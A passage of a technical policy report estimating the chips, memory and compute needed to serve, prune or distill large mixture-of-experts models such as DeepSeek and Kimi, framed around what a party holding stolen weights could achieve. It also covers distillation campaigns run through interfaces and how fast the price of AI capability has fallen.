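> requests per chip = (memory per chip − 671 GB ÷ number of chips) ÷ cache per request

A request with 8,192 tokens of context needs about 0.58 GB of cache. If ten H100s share one copy of the weights, the weights take up 67 of each chip's 80 GB, leaving room for 22 requests. If 144 H100s share a copy, the weights take up only 5 GB per chip, leaving room for 131. In both cases a chip needs about 24 milliseconds per step to read its full memory, so each chip in the larger group produces about six times as many tokens.

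The next table shows ideal decode speeds in tokens per second per chip. They account for attention but not communication between chips, so real speeds are much lower.

| Chips sharing one copy of the weights | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Too little memory | 880 |
| 10 | 940 | 1,300 |
| 16 | 2,800 | 1,300 |
| 32 | 4,300 | 1,300 |
| 144 | 5,500 | 1,300 |

As the group of chips grows, the H20's speed per chip stops improving almost at once, because the H20 has more memory than the H100 and is limited first by its arithmetic speed. An operator with H20s therefore loses little by running many groups of sixteen. H100s need a much larger group to reach their best speed per chip, though a group of 32 already reaches more than three quarters of the per-chip speed of a group of 144.

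Newer models need more memory. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them per token, with 16 of its 896 experts active. *InferenceX Articles* (2026), by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the model's weights at about 1,490 GB in a 4-bit format. Sixteen H20s could just hold them, with almost no memory left for users' requests.

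Newer chips have more memory, so fewer of them are needed to serve a large model. DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 1.6 trillion parameters, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, but two of the competitive configurations SemiAnalysis describes for it use only 28 GB200s and 40 GB300s, respectively. Artificial Analysis' *Inference Serving Configurations* lists a setup for the smaller DeepSeek V4.1 Flash that uses just eight of Nvidia's latest chips.

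### Dividing the work among chips

Operators spread a large model over many chips with expert parallelism, which puts different experts on different chips. Each chip computes attention for its own requests. In every expert layer, it sends each token to the chips that hold the chosen experts and then collects the results.

DeepSeek decodes on groups of 144 H800s, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*. Each chip holds two routed experts per layer and a copy of the shared expert. If every chip has 128 requests, each routed expert receives an average of 576 tokens per step. In a group of eight chips with the same number of requests per chip, each routed expert would receive only 32 tokens, and each chip would have to read 32 routed experts per layer instead of two.

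Some experts are used more than others, and the whole group of chips has to wait for the one with the most work. DeepSeek's 144 chips have 288 places for 256 experts, so the operator can fill the other 32 with duplicate experts to spread the load. This doesn't fully solve the problem. Huawei's engineers estimate that perfect balance would raise their prefill speed by 18%, and the figures they cite for H100s imply the same gain.

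Chips also lose time waiting for data from each other. DeepSeek splits each batch in two so that a chip can process one half while it exchanges data for the other.

Large operators also put prefill (reading the prompt) and decode (writing the answer) on separate chips. Reading a long prompt keeps a chip's arithmetic circuits busy for some time, which delays any answers the same chip is writing for other users. With separate pools, the prefill chips build the KV cache and send it to the decode chips, and the operator can size each pool to demand. DeepSeek's prefill groups have only 32 chips because prompts supply enough tokens to keep each expert busy.

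### DeepSeek's account of its own service

DeepSeek published figures for one day of serving V3 and R1, from February 27 to 28, 2025. It used an average of 226.75 servers with eight H800s each, or 1,814 chips, and processed 608 billion input tokens and 168 billion output tokens, according to The Decoder. Usage peaked at 278 servers, according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*. Each server handled about 73,700 input tokens per second in prefill, including cached tokens, or 14,800 output tokens per second in decode.

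These numbers imply that about 95 servers did prefill and 131 did decode. At that ratio, one decode group of 144 chips needs about 105 prefill chips, so the smallest balanced version of DeepSeek's system has roughly 250 chips.

Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* gives the average output speed as 20 to 22 tokens per second for each answer, so DeepSeek was writing about 93,000 answers at once. The intelligence agency in the earlier example would need about 2,000 H800s to run its 100,000 agents at this speed with contexts of about 5,000 tokens. Ant Group's measurements imply that the agency would need about 6,200 H20s at a similar speed.

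DeepSeek also reported a theoretical profit margin of 545%. According to Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins*, the company put its daily cost at $87,072, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour, and its daily revenue at $562,027. The 545% is profit divided by cost; profit would be 85% of revenue.

The real profit was much lower. DeepSeek calculated the revenue as if users had paid R1's price for every token, but V3 cost less, the website and app were free, and customers got a discount at night, as the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (2025) explains. The cost figure also covers only chip rental, so it leaves out salaries, research and model training. Still, chip rental equaled only 15.5% of the theoretical revenue.

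### DeepSeek-R1 on Huawei's chips

CloudMatrix384 is a Huawei system that links 384 Ascend 910C chips so closely that data moves between servers almost as fast as within one. In 2025, engineers from Huawei and the Chinese company SiliconFlow tested DeepSeek-R1 on 256 of these chips, using 160 for decode and 96 for prefill. Each chip has two processors, so the decode group had 320 processors, enough for each to hold a single expert per layer.

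The chip has no circuits for 8-bit floating-point numbers, so the engineers converted the model to 8-bit integers without retraining it. On 16 benchmarks, no score fell more than 0.8 points below that of DeepSeek's own service. The table compares decode speeds from *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* with results the paper cites for Nvidia chips.

| Chip and test | Context (tokens) | Requests per chip | Time per token | Tokens per second per chip |
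|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C, Huawei's test | 4,096 | 96 | 49 ms | 1,943 |
| H800, DeepSeek's test | 4,096 | 128 | 50 ms | 2,325 |
| H100, SGLang with simulated speculative decoding | 4,000 | 128 | 56 ms | 2,172 |
| H800, average of DeepSeek's service | 4,989 | Not given | About 50 ms | 1,850 |

Huawei emphasizes that its system produces more tokens per unit of peak arithmetic speed than any of the others. That ratio is a fair measure of its software, but it doesn't show how many chips an operator needs. Per chip, the Ascend 910C was 11% to 16% slower than the Nvidia chips in the two comparable tests. It beat only the average of DeepSeek's live service, which handled real, uneven traffic.

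This is still a strong result for a Chinese chip. At the same limit of 50 milliseconds per token and with prompts of about the same length, Ant Group got 675 tokens per second from an H20, about a third of the Ascend's rate. The Ascend's rate falls to 974 tokens per second at a limit of 30 milliseconds and to 538 at 15 milliseconds.

The system uses a lot of electricity, however. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) report in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that Nvidia's competing GB200 rack does 2.6 times as much arithmetic per watt, and that Huawei's system needs 14 optical transceivers per chip for its network.

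The Nvidia chips in the table are also from an old generation. In an industry benchmark of DeepSeek-R1, Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra produced 4.7 to 5.2 times as many tokens per chip as the generation that includes the H100, according to Wccftech's *MLPerf v5.1 AI Inference Benchmark Showdown*. Together, the two comparisons suggest that one Blackwell Ultra does the work of five or six Ascend 910Cs, though this estimate is rough because the tests differed.

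Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT should narrow the gap. Cunningham estimates from a model of the hardware that one GB300, a Blackwell Ultra chip, serves as many tokens as 2.9 to 3.3 of the Huawei chips, with about the same energy use per token. This has not been measured, but it is plausible because the GB300 has about twice the memory bandwidth and five times the arithmetic speed. DeepSeek's founder reportedly told investors that four Huawei chips equal one Nvidia chip.

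DeepSeek has served part of its V4 traffic on Huawei chips since the model's release in April 2026, according to Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*. DeepSeek said at the time that its capacity would stay limited until Huawei shipped large Ascend 950PR systems in quantity, according to Chow and Chen in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China's AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*. DeepSeek still needed more Chinese chips even though it had good software for them.

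### Fast links and skilled engineers

Expert parallelism moves a lot of data. In Huawei's system, each token requires sending 7.5 KB to an expert and 14 KB back. Each token goes to eight experts in each of the model's 58 expert layers, so generating one token moves about 10 MB. Shan and colleagues infer from DeepSeek's figures that a simple implementation for V4 Flash would spend close to half of its expert-layer time on these transfers.

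*InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) measured the benefit of fast links between chips by comparing Nvidia's GB200, which comes in racks of 72 closely linked chips, with the similar B200, which comes in servers of eight. At 60 tokens per second for each user, a GB200 produced almost three times as many tokens as a B200. At 130 tokens per second, the advantage nearly disappeared, because batches were so small that eight chips could handle them. Fast links therefore matter most to operators who want maximum output at moderate speed, as those with few chips would.

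The software matters as much as the links. When DeepSeek released V4 Pro, AMD's MI355X could run it at only one or two tokens per second per user. According to Shan and colleagues, AMD's engineers raised throughput more than a hundredfold in 26 days on the same chips, mostly by replacing generic code with code written for the hardware. On Nvidia's B200, where the first version already worked well, software improvements still brought a gain of about 1.7 times in six weeks. Software errors can also be hard to spot. One of Nvidia's serving programs used the wrong size for some of the model's internal data and produced faulty text without crashing, and nobody noticed for about a week.

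These engineers worked on a model that anyone could download, and they shared most of their improvements. Someone who stole a closed model with an unusual design would have to do this work in secret, unless they also stole the owner's serving software. This would probably delay a capable organization by weeks or months. AI coding agents can shorten the delay, although SemiAnalysis notes that new kinds of optimization still need expert judgment.

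### Removing experts from a trained model

The developer decides during training how many experts a model has and how many each token uses. Anyone who obtains the weights gets a model that already does little arithmetic per token because of this design, so estimates of how many chips the model needs already include this reduction.

However, a holder can delete some of the experts. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, most of them at the American chip company Cerebras, describe a method that needs no training. It runs sample texts through the model and scores each expert:

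> score = average of (router weight × size of the expert's output), over the tokens sent to that expert

The software then deletes the lowest-scoring experts in each layer, and the router chooses among the rest. The average covers only the tokens that an expert processed, so a specialist that the router seldom uses can still get a high score.

Lasby and colleagues tested the method on two large models. Kimi K2, with about a trillion parameters, already had 4-bit weights.

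| Test | Qwen3-Coder 480B, original | 25% of experts removed | 50% removed | Kimi K2, original | 25% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 63.6 | 62.4 | 61.9 | 63.1 | 64.0 | 62.4 |
| Fixing bugs in real software | 54.0 | 54.0 | 52.2 | 55.4 | 58.0 | 57.6 |
| Using tools over several turns | 38.0 | 39.2 | 37.1 | 35.5 | 26.3 | 16.4 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 75.0 | 74.8 | 69.2 | 78.0 | 77.3 | 64.3 |

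Both models programmed about as well after losing half their experts. But Kimi K2's score on using tools over several turns, which many agents depend on, fell by more than half. Coding scores collapsed, in some cases to zero, when Lasby and colleagues used general web text instead of programming examples as the sample texts. The method seems to turn a general model into a more specialized one, which may be all that someone looking for software vulnerabilities needs.

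Removing experts can hurt a model more in everyday use than on benchmarks. Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026), in *Prune, Don't Merge*, tested two models with about 30 billion parameters on five tasks from the web-hosting company Hostinger. With a quarter of its experts removed, the better model wrote marketing emails as well as before, but its share of acceptable website descriptions fell from 93.5% to 80.5%. With half removed, its email score fell from 70.2 to 45.2, mostly because of broken formatting, such as invalid code or text that never ended. Such errors could make an agent fail completely, since other programs have to read its output. Much larger models may have more experts to spare.

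Merging similar experts works worse than deleting them. The router normally mixes two experts in different proportions for each token, but merging them fixes the proportions. When Rasymas and Kvedaras reduced the number of experts by a quarter, the better model kept 93.6% of its quality on writing tasks with deletion and 62.5% with merging.

Deleting experts saves memory but not arithmetic, because each token still uses eight experts. Removing half of DeepSeek-V3's experts would shrink the model from 671 GB to about 344 GB at 8 bits. By the earlier calculation, a single server with eight H20s would go from 880 to 1,300 tokens per second per chip. Groups of sixteen H20s would gain nothing, since arithmetic already limits them, and groups of 144 H100s would gain about 3%. The intelligence agency, with thousands of chips, would give up quality and get almost no extra agents.

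### Keeping experts in ordinary memory

Someone with only a few chips can also keep the experts in the server's ordinary memory, which is much cheaper, and leave the rest of the model on the AI chip. The chip then has to fetch experts over a slower connection. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* gives 256 GB per second as a typical speed within a server. At that speed, fetching the 20 GB of routed experts for one token takes about 80 milliseconds, so a single user would get at most 12 tokens per second, or about twice that with 4-bit experts.

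This arrangement would be slow even with batching. A single H20 would have room for the caches of about 138 requests, but together they would need nearly all the experts at every step, and fetching those would take 2.5 seconds each time. The chip would produce about 55 tokens per second in total, compared with 1,300 as part of a group of sixteen.

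## Distillation into smaller models

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a stronger one, the teacher. Quantization and cache compression keep the original model mostly intact, but distillation can produce a new one that needs a fraction of the arithmetic and memory. Students have come close to their teachers in mathematics and programming. They fall further behind in general knowledge, and there is little evidence on whether they can do long agent tasks.

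### Ways to learn from a teacher

The simplest method uses only the teacher's text. The teacher answers a large set of questions, writing out its reasoning, and the student trains to predict this text token by token.

A student can learn more from the teacher's probabilities. In the earlier example, a large model continued "The car is" with "red" 40% of the time, "blue" 40% and "green" 20%. A written answer contains only one of these words, but the full probabilities also tell the student that "blue" is just as good and "green" half as likely. If p is the teacher's probability for a token and q the student's, training reduces this quantity:

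> loss at each position = sum over all possible tokens of p × log(p ÷ q)

The loss is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

Both methods usually train the student on text that the teacher wrote. In use, the student makes mistakes that the teacher would not make, ends up in situations it never trained on, and goes further wrong. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write its own attempts. The teacher then reads each attempt and assigns a probability to every token in it:

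> penalty for a token = log(q ÷ p)

If the student writes "red" when it gives that word a 60% probability and the teacher gives it 40%, the penalty is 0.41. If the student writes "green" when it gives that word 10% and the teacher gives it 20%, the penalty is −0.69, which is a reward. The teacher only has to read the text, which is faster than writing an answer of the same length.

*On-Policy Distillation*, from the American AI company Thinking Machines, compares three training methods to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and finding out only who won. Training on a teacher model's text is like watching a grandmaster play from positions a beginner will rarely reach. On-policy distillation is like having a coach grade each of your own moves.

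### What the weights add

Someone who buys answers through an interface that returns only text is mostly limited to the simplest method. Many American developers also hide their models' reasoning, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS. Someone who has the weights can read all of the reasoning and compute any of the model's output probabilities, with no rate limits and no account that can be closed.

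The complete set of probabilities may matter less than access to the teacher during training. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained a student using only the teacher's probability for each token the student wrote. This worked about as well as using probabilities for the 16 or 64 tokens the student considered most likely. Getting even one probability per token requires running the teacher on the student's text.

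A holder can also make the student by cutting down the teacher. Pruning removes whole layers or parts of layers, as with the deleted experts in the previous section, and distillation then restores lost performance. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) reports that Minitron, which combines these two steps, shrank models two- to fourfold using less than 3% of the original training data. In *SlimQwen* (2026), students cut from a mixture-of-experts model did better than students trained from scratch with the same training budget.

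*Small LLMs* (2026) found that pruned models beat models trained from scratch when both trained on the same number of tokens, but by less at higher pruning ratios. A model trained from scratch for longer could overtake a pruned model that had lost entire components. A fourfold cut would leave DeepSeek-V3 with about 170 billion parameters, so a thief who wants a 10-billion-parameter student would have to cut much further, and might do as well to start from a small model that anyone can download.

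### How close students have come

DeepSeek generated 800,000 samples with its reasoning model R1 and trained six open models from the Qwen and Llama families on those samples. The table gives results for five of these models, as reported in DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

| Model | Parameters used per token | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
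|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama student | 70 billion | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

The students with 32 and 70 billion parameters save less than their size suggests because they are dense. Excluding attention, the 32-billion-parameter student needs 86% as much arithmetic per token as R1, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama student needs almost twice as much. They mainly save memory. With 8-bit weights, the 32-billion-parameter student fits on a single H20, while R1 needs seven. The 14-billion-parameter student also reduces arithmetic by a factor of 2.6.

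DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could do as well without distillation. It trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, and the model scored 47.0 on AIME, compared with 72.6 for the distilled model of the same size. The distilled models had no reinforcement learning, so their scores are probably below the best that models of their size can reach.

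The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares distillation with reinforcement learning more directly. Qwen's developers trained their smaller models first on text from larger ones and then with on-policy distillation. For an 8-billion-parameter model, they tried both methods from the same starting point, using only mathematics and programming questions:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Programming | Chip-hours |
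|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's text only | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | Not given |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the chip time. It also raised the share of AIME 2024 problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts from 90.0% to 93.3%, while reinforcement learning left this share unchanged. The comparison omits the cost of training the teacher, which itself learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Someone who steals a model's abilities by distilling it also avoids that cost.

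Thinking Machines repeated the experiment with a similar model. On-policy distillation raised its AIME 2024 score from 60% to 70% using about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations. The company estimates that reaching 70% with more teacher-written text would have taken 9 to 30 times as many operations, depending on whether the text already existed. Wu, Han and Cai's *Lightning OPD* reached 69.9% with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model in 30 chip-hours by computing the teacher's probabilities in advance. The method requires the same teacher in both stages of training, and someone who has stolen a teacher model can meet that requirement.

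Many other recent results provide little evidence about shrinking models. According to the computing company VESSL AI, most laboratories in 2026 used on-policy distillation to merge the skills of several specialist models into one. The technique can also shorten a model's reasoning. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes doing this to a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on eight B200s without reducing its performance. The holder of a stolen model could use this to lower serving costs without making the model smaller, because it would generate fewer tokens.

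### When a teacher helps

Distillation is better than ordinary training only in some cases. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Apple researchers, reports experiments on students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, trained on up to 512 billion tokens. A formula fitted to the results predicts a student's error from its size, its training data and the teacher's own error. If a suitable teacher already exists, as it does for a thief, distillation is the better use of compute up to a threshold that rises with the student's size. If the developer has to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training is better.

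Busbridge and colleagues found that improving the teacher beyond some point made the student worse, because the student could no longer imitate it well. *A Brief Overview* (2026) also warns that on-policy training can become unstable when the student is much weaker than the teacher. Someone with only a very strong teacher and a small student might avoid these problems by first distilling into a medium-sized model and using that as the teacher.

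Li and colleagues found that distillation also requires the teacher and student to reason in similar ways, and the teacher to have capabilities the student has not already learned. A 7-billion-parameter teacher barely improved a 1.5-billion-parameter student from the same training pipeline, but it helped much more after further reinforcement learning. A stolen frontier model would probably have many capabilities that an open student lacks. It might reason differently from the student, but training the student on the teacher's text first reduces that problem.

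Prompts from the teacher's own training also helped in these experiments, and a thief who has only the weights would lack them.

### Where students fall short

DeepSeek's students look weaker on tests outside the core of their training. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives these scores for R1 and its 32-billion-parameter student:

| Test | DeepSeek-R1 | 32-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| Standard mathematics problems | 97.3 | 94.3 |
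| AIME 2024 | 79.8 | 72.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 70.0 | 49.6 |
| AIME 2024 in 55 languages | 73.5 | 44.6 |
| Conversation (Arena-Hard) | 92.3 | 60.8 |
| Following instructions in several languages | 67.7 | 31.3 |
| Regional knowledge in 44 languages | 82.7 | 68.0 |

The student scores 7 points below its teacher on AIME 2024 but 20 points below on AIME 2025, which took place after DeepSeek released both models. The older test may therefore understate the gap. The student also does much worse at math when the same questions are asked in other languages.

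Broader training fixes some of this. Qwen's developers distilled general conversation as well as reasoning, and their students lost much less:

| Test | Qwen3 235B, 22 billion active | Qwen3 30B, 3 billion active | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 85.7 | 80.4 | 76.0 | 73.8 |
| Conversation (Arena-Hard) | 95.6 | 91.0 | 85.8 | 76.6 |
| Calling software tools | 70.8 | 69.1 | 68.1 | 65.9 |
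| Graduate-level science | 71.1 | 65.8 | 62.0 | 55.9 |
| Regional knowledge in 44 languages | 78.7 | 71.9 | 67.8 | 61.8 |

The 235-billion-parameter model was one of two teachers. The most impressive result is the 30-billion-parameter student, which uses about a seventh as many parameters per token as that teacher and scores only 2 to 7 points lower on these tests. Knowledge scores fall faster than tool-use scores as the models shrink, probably because a smaller model has less room to store facts. A student with access to documents can look facts up, but it needs some background knowledge to search for the right ones. Thinking Machines also cites research in which students copied a teacher's confident style but not its accuracy.

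None of these tests involves working for hours on one task, and Li and colleagues found a reason to doubt that on-policy distillation would teach this well. They cut off a student model's long attempts at mathematics problems at different points and had the teacher model continue. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's when it continued after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points higher after 16,000, because by then it was continuing work very unlike its own. Training worked best with answers of up to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens and became unstable at 10,000 or more.

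Every task in these experiments was mathematical, and the student had only 1.5 billion parameters, so larger models may do better. Li and colleagues suggest using the teacher for short stretches and rewarding the student for the final result of longer ones, which would bring back some of the cost of reinforcement learning.

### When distillation pays for itself

Distillation takes a lot of computing at the start and saves some on every token afterwards. Suppose a teacher with 37 billion active parameters writes 100 billion tokens. At two operations per active parameter, this takes 7.4 × 10²¹ operations. A student with 10 billion parameters then trains on the text once, at six operations per parameter and token, which takes 6 × 10²¹. From then on, each token takes 20 billion operations instead of 74 billion, a saving of 5.4 × 10¹⁰:

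> break-even = (7.4 × 10²¹ + 6 × 10²¹) ÷ (5.4 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 250 billion tokens

This is a small amount for a large service. DeepSeek's servers generated 168 billion tokens in one day in early 2025. The intelligence agency's 20,000 agents would generate about 35 billion a day at 20 tokens per second each, so the agency would break even in about a week.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

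| Changed assumption | Operations to make the student | Operations saved per token | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 × 10²² | 5.4 × 10¹⁰ | 248 billion tokens |
| Teacher has 100 billion active parameters | 2.6 × 10²² | 1.8 × 10¹¹ | 144 billion |
| Student has 3 billion active parameters | 9.2 × 10²¹ | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | 135 billion |
| Student has 32 billion parameters | 2.66 × 10²² | 1.0 × 10¹⁰ | 2.7 trillion |
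| 6.4 billion training tokens | 8.6 × 10²⁰ | 5.4 × 10¹⁰ | 16 billion |
| 444 billion training tokens | 5.9 × 10²² | 5.4 × 10¹⁰ | 1.1 trillion |
| Student needs twice as many tokens per task | 1.34 × 10²² | 3.4 × 10¹⁰ | 394 billion |

The 6.4 billion tokens are Epoch AI's estimate, reported by CNAS, of the data DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. The 444 billion are 3% of DeepSeek-V3's original training data, about the most that Minitron's results suggest for a pruned model. The last row shows the saving for each token the teacher would have written. The student saves nothing if it needs to write more than 3.7 times as many tokens as the teacher.

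The calculation leaves out attention, prompts, failed experiments and any later reinforcement learning. It also assumes that all the teacher's text is usable, but developers usually discard wrong or repetitive answers. If they discard half, the break-even rises to about 385 billion tokens. But an agency that already runs the stolen model can save its ordinary output for training. Its 20,000 agents would write 100 billion tokens in three days, and the break-even would fall to about 110 billion because the teacher would need no extra computing.

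Chip time matters more than the number of operations because generating text uses chips inefficiently. Ant Group got 714 tokens per second from an H20. At that rate, a thousand H20s would take about 40 hours to generate 100 billion tokens. Training the student would take another 28 hours if the chips ran at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. A state could easily spare a thousand chips for three days, and it could try again several times if the first attempt failed.

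The student may also reduce chip time by less than it reduces arithmetic. A student built like Llama 3.1 8B stores 131 KB of cache per token of context, nearly twice as much as DeepSeek-V3. By the earlier formulas, at 8,192 tokens of context, an H20 could produce about 3,400 tokens per second with this student, 2.6 times the 1,300 it could produce with DeepSeek-V3. At 100,000 tokens of context, the student would be only about 1.7 times as fast. A student with a more compact cache would have a larger speedup.

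The agency could also divide its work, giving routine steps to the student and hard ones to the stolen model. If the student took a tenth as much chip time per token, it would have to do 89% of the work for the agency to get its fivefold gain. That seems possible for searching code or sorting documents, but less so for an operation where most steps are hard.

### Distillation through interfaces

A rival can get some of these gains without stealing weights by training its own model on another model's answers, which it can buy or get through fraudulent accounts. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had exchanged more than 16 million messages with its Claude models in this way. CNAS cites an estimate that the exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. It says each company's share was orders of magnitude larger than R1's fine-tuning data, but its own figures imply a factor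 of about 8 to 21 if the shares were equal.

The teacher generates this text on its owner's chips, so the rival can save its own chips for training and serving. In the break-even example, the teacher accounts for 55% of the operations needed to make the student. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that distillation therefore undercuts the purpose of chip controls. CNAS instead wants to tighten the controls, because a rival still needs chips to train on the text and deploy the student. Because of that need, distillation only partly weakens the controls.

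It is hard to tell how much the Chinese companies gained. CNAS acknowledges that a proper test would mean training the same model with and without the extracted text, which outsiders can't do. The companies that reported the campaigns also compete with the companies they accuse. Some transfer happens without any campaign. DeepSeek acknowledges in *DeepSeek-R1* that the web pages in its training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it says it did not add them deliberately.

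American developers' defenses in 2026 include hiding the model's reasoning, checking customers' identities and using classifiers to detect suspicious traffic. Anthropic is also working on ways to make its models' answers less useful for training. Just Security considers these measures insufficient because the operators of the distillation campaigns replaced banned accounts within hours, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Operators can also spread their requests over several cloud companies, whose privacy promises limit what they share with the developers. But operators cannot hide their questions from the company running the model, so classifiers can still look for prompts that seem designed to produce training data.

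## How fast the price of a given capability has fallen

The price of reaching a given score on common AI tests has fallen about 13-fold a year. Most of that fall probably comes from new models, better chips and competition between sellers. The output of a given model on a given type of chip has grown much more slowly, perhaps 1.5-fold in a typical year, and on some older chips it has stopped growing. Someone with stolen weights can count only on this slower growth.

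### The 13-fold estimate

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks at different times over three years. The benchmarks covered mathematics, the hard sciences and games of skill such as chess. On average, the price fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year (0.53⁴ leaves about 8% of the original price). It fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. Coarser data suggest that prices have fallen at this overall pace since November 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3.

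The main example is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. A version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 released in January 2025 could score 75% for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall in price. This example is far from typical, since a 13-fold fall each year would have lowered the price only about 47-fold in 18 months.

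The price of a given level of performance falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. Roodman and Bye found that the price initially falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the rate slows steadily in between, the price falls about 38-fold in the first year and 9-fold in the second. They suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium before competition removes it. A thief who runs a stolen model on its own chips never pays that premium, so its removal doesn't lower the thief's costs.

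In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 53 points on its Intelligence Index, a combined score from many tests. Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost per task. Even at the initial rate of 75-fold a year, a fall of that size would take about two and a half months. A single pair of models can't establish a trend, but this pair illustrates the thief's problem. Astra would not have made the weights of Claude Fable 5.1 any cheaper to run for someone who had stolen them.

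### A lower estimate from old price lists

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower fall of about 5- to 10-fold a year. They collected price lists from April 2024 to November 2025 through the Internet Archive and took the lowest price for each model. They then multiplied the price per token by the number of tokens the model had used on each benchmark, and fitted this equation:

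> log(cost of running the benchmark) = constant + b₁ × (rescaled score) + b₂ × time

The rescaling stretches scores near 0% and 100%, where each further point takes more computing. The number of interest is b₂, which shows how fast the cost changes for models with equal scores. For GPQA Diamond, it comes to −1.67 per year, and e^1.67 gives a 5.3-fold yearly fall. The main results include only models that offered a better score or a lower price than those before them:

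| Benchmark | Yearly fall, all models | 90% confidence interval | Yearly fall, open-weight models | Open-weight models, adjusted for cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Practice AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7-fold | 3.3-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | Too few models | Too few models |

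In the last two columns, Gundlach and colleagues try to separate the effects of technology and economics on price. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so they expect competition to keep its price near the cost of the chips. If so, its price falls because of better technology, not thinner margins. They then divide the yearly rate of decline by 1.43 to account for hardware costs, which they assume fall by 30% a year. This leaves a fall of about threefold a year, which they estimate is due to algorithmic progress. That includes better serving software, but also better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs, most of which require a new model.

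Both adjustments are rough. Hosts of open models may have large margins. The cloud company Crusoe charged $1.35 per million input tokens and $5.40 per million output tokens for DeepSeek-R1, and Patel and colleagues estimate that it earned gross margins of up to 83% on input and 45% on output. The estimate assumes excellent software and no idle chips, so the real margins were probably lower. But if such margins have been shrinking, part of the fall in open-weight prices is economic too.

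The hardware adjustment may also be too small for large mixture-of-experts models. Patel and colleagues found that Nvidia's Blackwell generation produced 9.7 times as many tokens per dollar as Hopper when each user received 40 tokens per second, and up to 65 times as many at 116 tokens per second. Even spread over three years, a 9.7-fold gain more than doubles tokens per dollar each year. Some of the gain comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which Hopper chips lack. Blackwell probably had a limited effect on prices before November 2025, when Gundlach and colleagues' data end, but it should matter more for estimates that include 2026.

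The threefold figure is very uncertain even without these problems. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the GPQA Diamond estimate of 3.22-fold a year and gives a 90% confidence interval of 1.54 to 6.75. Over two years, that interval compounds to a fall of between 2.4-fold and 46-fold.

Because the estimate comes from a small set of open models over a short period, Tadepalli averages it with three others, two for training language models and one for image recognition. The lowest of these is about 1.1-fold a year because it leaves out improvements whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. The average is 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli's estimate of whether AI progress would accelerate by itself depends on this rate more than on all the other inputs combined.

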